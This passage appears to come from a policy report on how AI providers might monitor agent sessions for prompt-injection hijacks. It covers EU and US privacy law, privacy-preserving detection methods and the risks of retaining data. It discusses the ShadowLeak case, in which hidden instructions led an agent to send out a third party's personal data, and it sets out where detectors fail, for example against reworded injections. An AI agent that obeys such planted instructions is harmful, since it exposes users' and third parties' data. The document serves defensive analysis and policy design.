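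Recital 47, in the GDPR's preamble, lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Recital 49 lists network and information security, which fits hijacking better. Both cover only data processing that is strictly necessary. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may also collect no more than its purpose requires. If a provider could detect the same hijacks just from where agents send data, it would struggle to justify storing emails. But detectors that don't read content have high false-positive rates, which supports the argument that the provider needs to read some of it.

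Responsibility depends on who decides why the data is used. Usually the business customer decides, which makes it the controller, and the provider is a processor that follows the customer's instructions. OpenAI has a data processing addendum for this relationship, and European customers sign it with OpenAI's Irish company (OpenAI, 2025). A provider that analyses one customer's data to protect others is probably pursuing its own purpose, so it would become a controller for that analysis and need its own legal basis.

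Data about health, religion, union membership and some other subjects has stronger protection, and a company cannot process it on the basis of legitimate interest alone. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that this protection can extend to a whole set of data collected together if the set contains even one sensitive item, as most mailboxes do.

The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications. It forbids anyone except the users from intercepting or storing messages without the users' consent, with narrow exceptions. Since December 2020 this rule has covered email and messaging services. It is unclear whether the rule covers agents, because an agent is software that a user instructs but it also reads and sends other people's messages. Virus and spam filtering is the most encouraging precedent for providers. In a 2006 opinion, European data-protection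 authorities accepted that an email service may scan messages automatically to keep the service secure. That reasoning supports scanning much more strongly than 30 days of storage.

### American law

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting communications, but exempts a communications provider when the interception is necessary to deliver its service or protects its own "rights or property". In ShadowLeak, the user lost the data, not OpenAI, so a provider in that position would have to argue that protecting the user's data is part of delivering the service, or that hijacks also damage its own property.

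A provider could also rely on consent. Federal law generally requires the consent of only one party to a communication, and a user can give it by accepting the provider's terms. California and several other states require everyone's consent for at least some communications. In 2013 a federal court in California let a lawsuit over Gmail's scanning of email for advertising proceed, rejecting Google's argument that outsiders had consented by writing to Gmail users. Scanning for theft is easier to defend than scanning for advertising, but outsiders whose email an agent reads have agreed to no more than the outsiders in the Gmail case had.

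The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to access what is stored on its own service but restricts disclosure to others. This restriction, too, has an exception for protecting the provider's rights or property. The act is less strict about records that reveal no content, so a provider could probably share an attacker's domain with other companies more easily than a full URL. A full URL can reveal content, as in ShadowLeak, where it contained the stolen name and home address.

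The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies a clearer right to monitor their own systems, and those of consenting customers, for security threats. Congress wrote it to expire in September 2025 and then extended it only temporarily, so it is a poor legal basis for a permanent monitoring program.

### Settled and untested points

Security is a recognised reason to process personal data in the EU, and a provider in the US may monitor communications to protect itself. In the EU it also has to limit what it collects and how long it keeps it. Beyond that, providers are mostly reasoning from older services. Courts do not appear to have decided:

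- whether an agent's provider is a communications service under the ePrivacy Directive or the American exceptions;
- whether those American exceptions cover monitoring that mainly protects users;
- whether legitimate interest allows a provider to link sessions from unrelated customers;
- whether scanning a sensitive email and deleting it seconds later breaks the EU's rules on sensitive data.

Other people whose data appears in a user's mailbox have the least say in what the provider collects. In the email summary example, the personnel email contains a new employee's home address. That employee has no contract with the provider and may not know that a colleague uses an agent. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A provider would probably rely on that exception and publish a general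 notice. Monitoring intrudes on the employee's privacy, but it may also protect it, since the attacker steals the employee's address.

### Cards and employees as precedents

Card companies can monitor every payment without reading a conversation. A payment to a clinic or a church can still suggest something about the cardholder, but amounts and merchants reveal far less than a mailbox does. EU rules also require payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, whereas no comparable rule clearly requires an agent's provider to look for hijacks. The card precedent is therefore good support for recording the time, size and destination of each outgoing call, but much weaker support for storing documents.

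Employers sometimes read messages, but under limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages before dismissing him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not properly protected the engineer's privacy. Among other failings, they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Monitoring can also be limited technically, as in Google's Facade, which does not use the contents of documents.

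An employer also monitors its own systems for threats to itself, whereas a provider looks through someone else's documents, and notifying the user does not notify the people the user corresponds with. But an employee may have good reason to fear what an employer finds, while the user of a hijacked agent would usually want the provider to find the theft. That justifies monitoring most strongly if the provider uses the results only to protect the user, and much less if it also uses them to set prices, train models or report the user to an employer.

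### Metadata, scores and hashes

A provider can reduce what it stores in several ways, and each makes some hijacks harder to find. The simplest is to keep only metadata. A record that an agent contacted a new domain eight seconds after reading outside content would have been useful in ShadowLeak. But the provider can't tell from that record whether the user asked for the contact, and the best-known detectors that work without content flag far too many innocent sessions. Metadata can also be sensitive, because a list of domains may reveal an illness or a search for a divorce lawyer.

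A second option is to score the session while it runs, then delete the content and keep the score. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention (ZDR). The score records the detector's assessment at the time, but the provider can't rescore old sessions when it learns about a new attack. It also can't tell from a score of 0.9 whether the agent obeyed an attacker or did something harmless, such as opening a newsletter. The provider could partly make up for this by sending the evidence to the customer before deleting it.

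Hashing replaces each destination with a code, so that the provider can recognise the same destination again without storing its name. An ordinary hash hides very little, because only a few hundred million domain names are registered and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the one that matches. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret number, the key, which stops anyone without it from doing this. The provider can link sessions from different customers only if it uses the same key for all of them. Hashing also removes clues such as a domain's age or its resemblance to a supplier's name, unless the provider records them before hashing.

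Google creates what it calls "anonymized shingles" from logs of the one model it classes as a Google Frontier Model. Shingles are normally overlapping runs of words used to fingerprint documents. A provider that hashed shingles of the text agents receive could detect, without keeping the emails, that 25 customers' agents had read the same planted instructions. It would miss an attacker who reworded each message.

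### Clio and differential privacy

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A language model extracts attributes such as the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar conversations, and the model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts see only the groups that remain. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although their conversations did not look like violations individually.

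A provider could similarly group sessions by which unrequested actions the agent took. A large campaign might form a visible group. But if the minimum group size were 100 accounts, the provider would not see a campaign with 25 victims or any attack aimed at one person. Grouping by the user's task would not help, because a hijacked email summary would be grouped with millions of legitimate ones.

Differential privacy gives a stricter guarantee, by limiting how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. An analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

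P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the stronger the privacy. An analysis usually meets this condition by adding random noise to its results.

The definition itself prevents reliable detection of a single hijack. Let D contain a hijacked session and D′ an innocent session by the same person, and let S be all results that include an alert about that session. The probability on the left is then the detector's recall (R), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (F):

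R ≤ e^ε × F

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. A detector with a recall of 80% would have to flag at least 10.8% of innocent sessions, or more than a million of the 10 million in the running example. An alert could raise the probability that a session was hijacked from 1 in 100,000 to no more than about 1 in 13,500. A better detector cannot remove this limit, because the privacy guarantee requires the results to look almost the same whether or not any one session was hijacked.

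Noise distorts counts of many people less. Suppose the provider counts how many accounts contacted each of 200,000 outside domains, including each account in the count for only one new domain a day. Changing one account's data can then alter two counts by one each. For an ε of 2, the provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which usually shifts a count by only one or two in either direction. If it reports only domains with a noisy count above 15, noise alone would produce a false entry on about 3% of days. The report would almost always include a domain contacted by 25 hijacked accounts, but almost never one contacted by a single hijacked account.

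This depends on ignoring most of what each account does. If each account could count towards 20 domains, the noise would have to be 20 times larger and the threshold would rise to 300, so the 25-account campaign would also go undetected.

### Detection in the customer's environment

The provider can instead run its detector where the customer keeps the full traces, so that only an alert leaves the customer's systems. Anthropic is also testing a feature that exports telemetry to a service the customer chooses. The customer could then run its own detector and check where its agents send data against its supplier list.

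Customers then have to trust the detector, and providers have to trust the customer's copy of it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes two technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs software in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation proves which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly difficult for hijack detection, because the provider may want to change its detector within hours of a new attack, while a customer such as a bank may want to inspect each version first.

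The provider mainly loses the ability to compare activity across customers. It could recover some of this by sending every customer hashes of known malicious domains and asking for a count of matches. The provider would then find more victims of known campaigns, but no new campaigns. Customers could also report hashes of every new destination, which would help the provider find new campaigns but would recreate part of the central record that customers wanted to avoid.

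### Protection against theft and the risk of a store

The case for broad monitoring is that some victims have no other protection. In ShadowLeak, neither the user nor the user's company could see the theft. If OpenAI had kept no records either, the attacker might have been the only one with evidence of it. Monitoring also helps other customers, because one confirmed hijack can lead the provider to a malicious page that hundreds of agents have read. Refusing to monitor keeps the provider's staff out of users' documents but does not stop an attacker who is already reading them.

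The case against retention starts with its scale. A provider that handles 10 million sessions a day and keeps them for 30 days would hold 300 million sessions, of which about 3,000 would be hijacked if the prevalence were 1 in 100,000. The rest would come from users whose agents were not hijacked, and many would contain the data of several third parties. An intruder who reached the store could steal far more in one night than the hijackers took in a month. Staff might also misuse the data, or the company might later find new uses for it. Anthropic's controls on staff misuse are fairly strong on paper, because its staff cannot read retained conversations by default and a tamper-proof log records each access.

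Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order remained in force for new data until September, and the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it did not have their content. A policy that only restricts who can access stored content does not give the same protection against a legal demand.

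The length of storage matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose stored traces let a provider stop 20 hijacks a day that it would otherwise miss, and stopping each one saves $1,000. The benefit is $7.3 million a year. A breach that exposed all 300 million sessions, with an average harm of $10 per session, would cost $3 billion. Storage would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a breach were below about 1 in 400 a year. These amounts are invented, and they leave out the harm people suffer from being watched, even if nothing leaks.

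Keeping content for three days instead of 30 would reduce the exposed sessions to 30 million and raise the acceptable chance of a breach to about 1 in 40, if the benefit stayed the same. Much of the benefit might remain, because a provider has to link the sessions in a fast campaign within hours. The provider would lose most of its ability to find earlier victims of a malicious page discovered weeks later, but it could keep suspicious traces for longer and delete the rest. Storing content in each customer's own account also reduces the danger, because an intruder would have to break into many accounts to steal as much as a central store holds.
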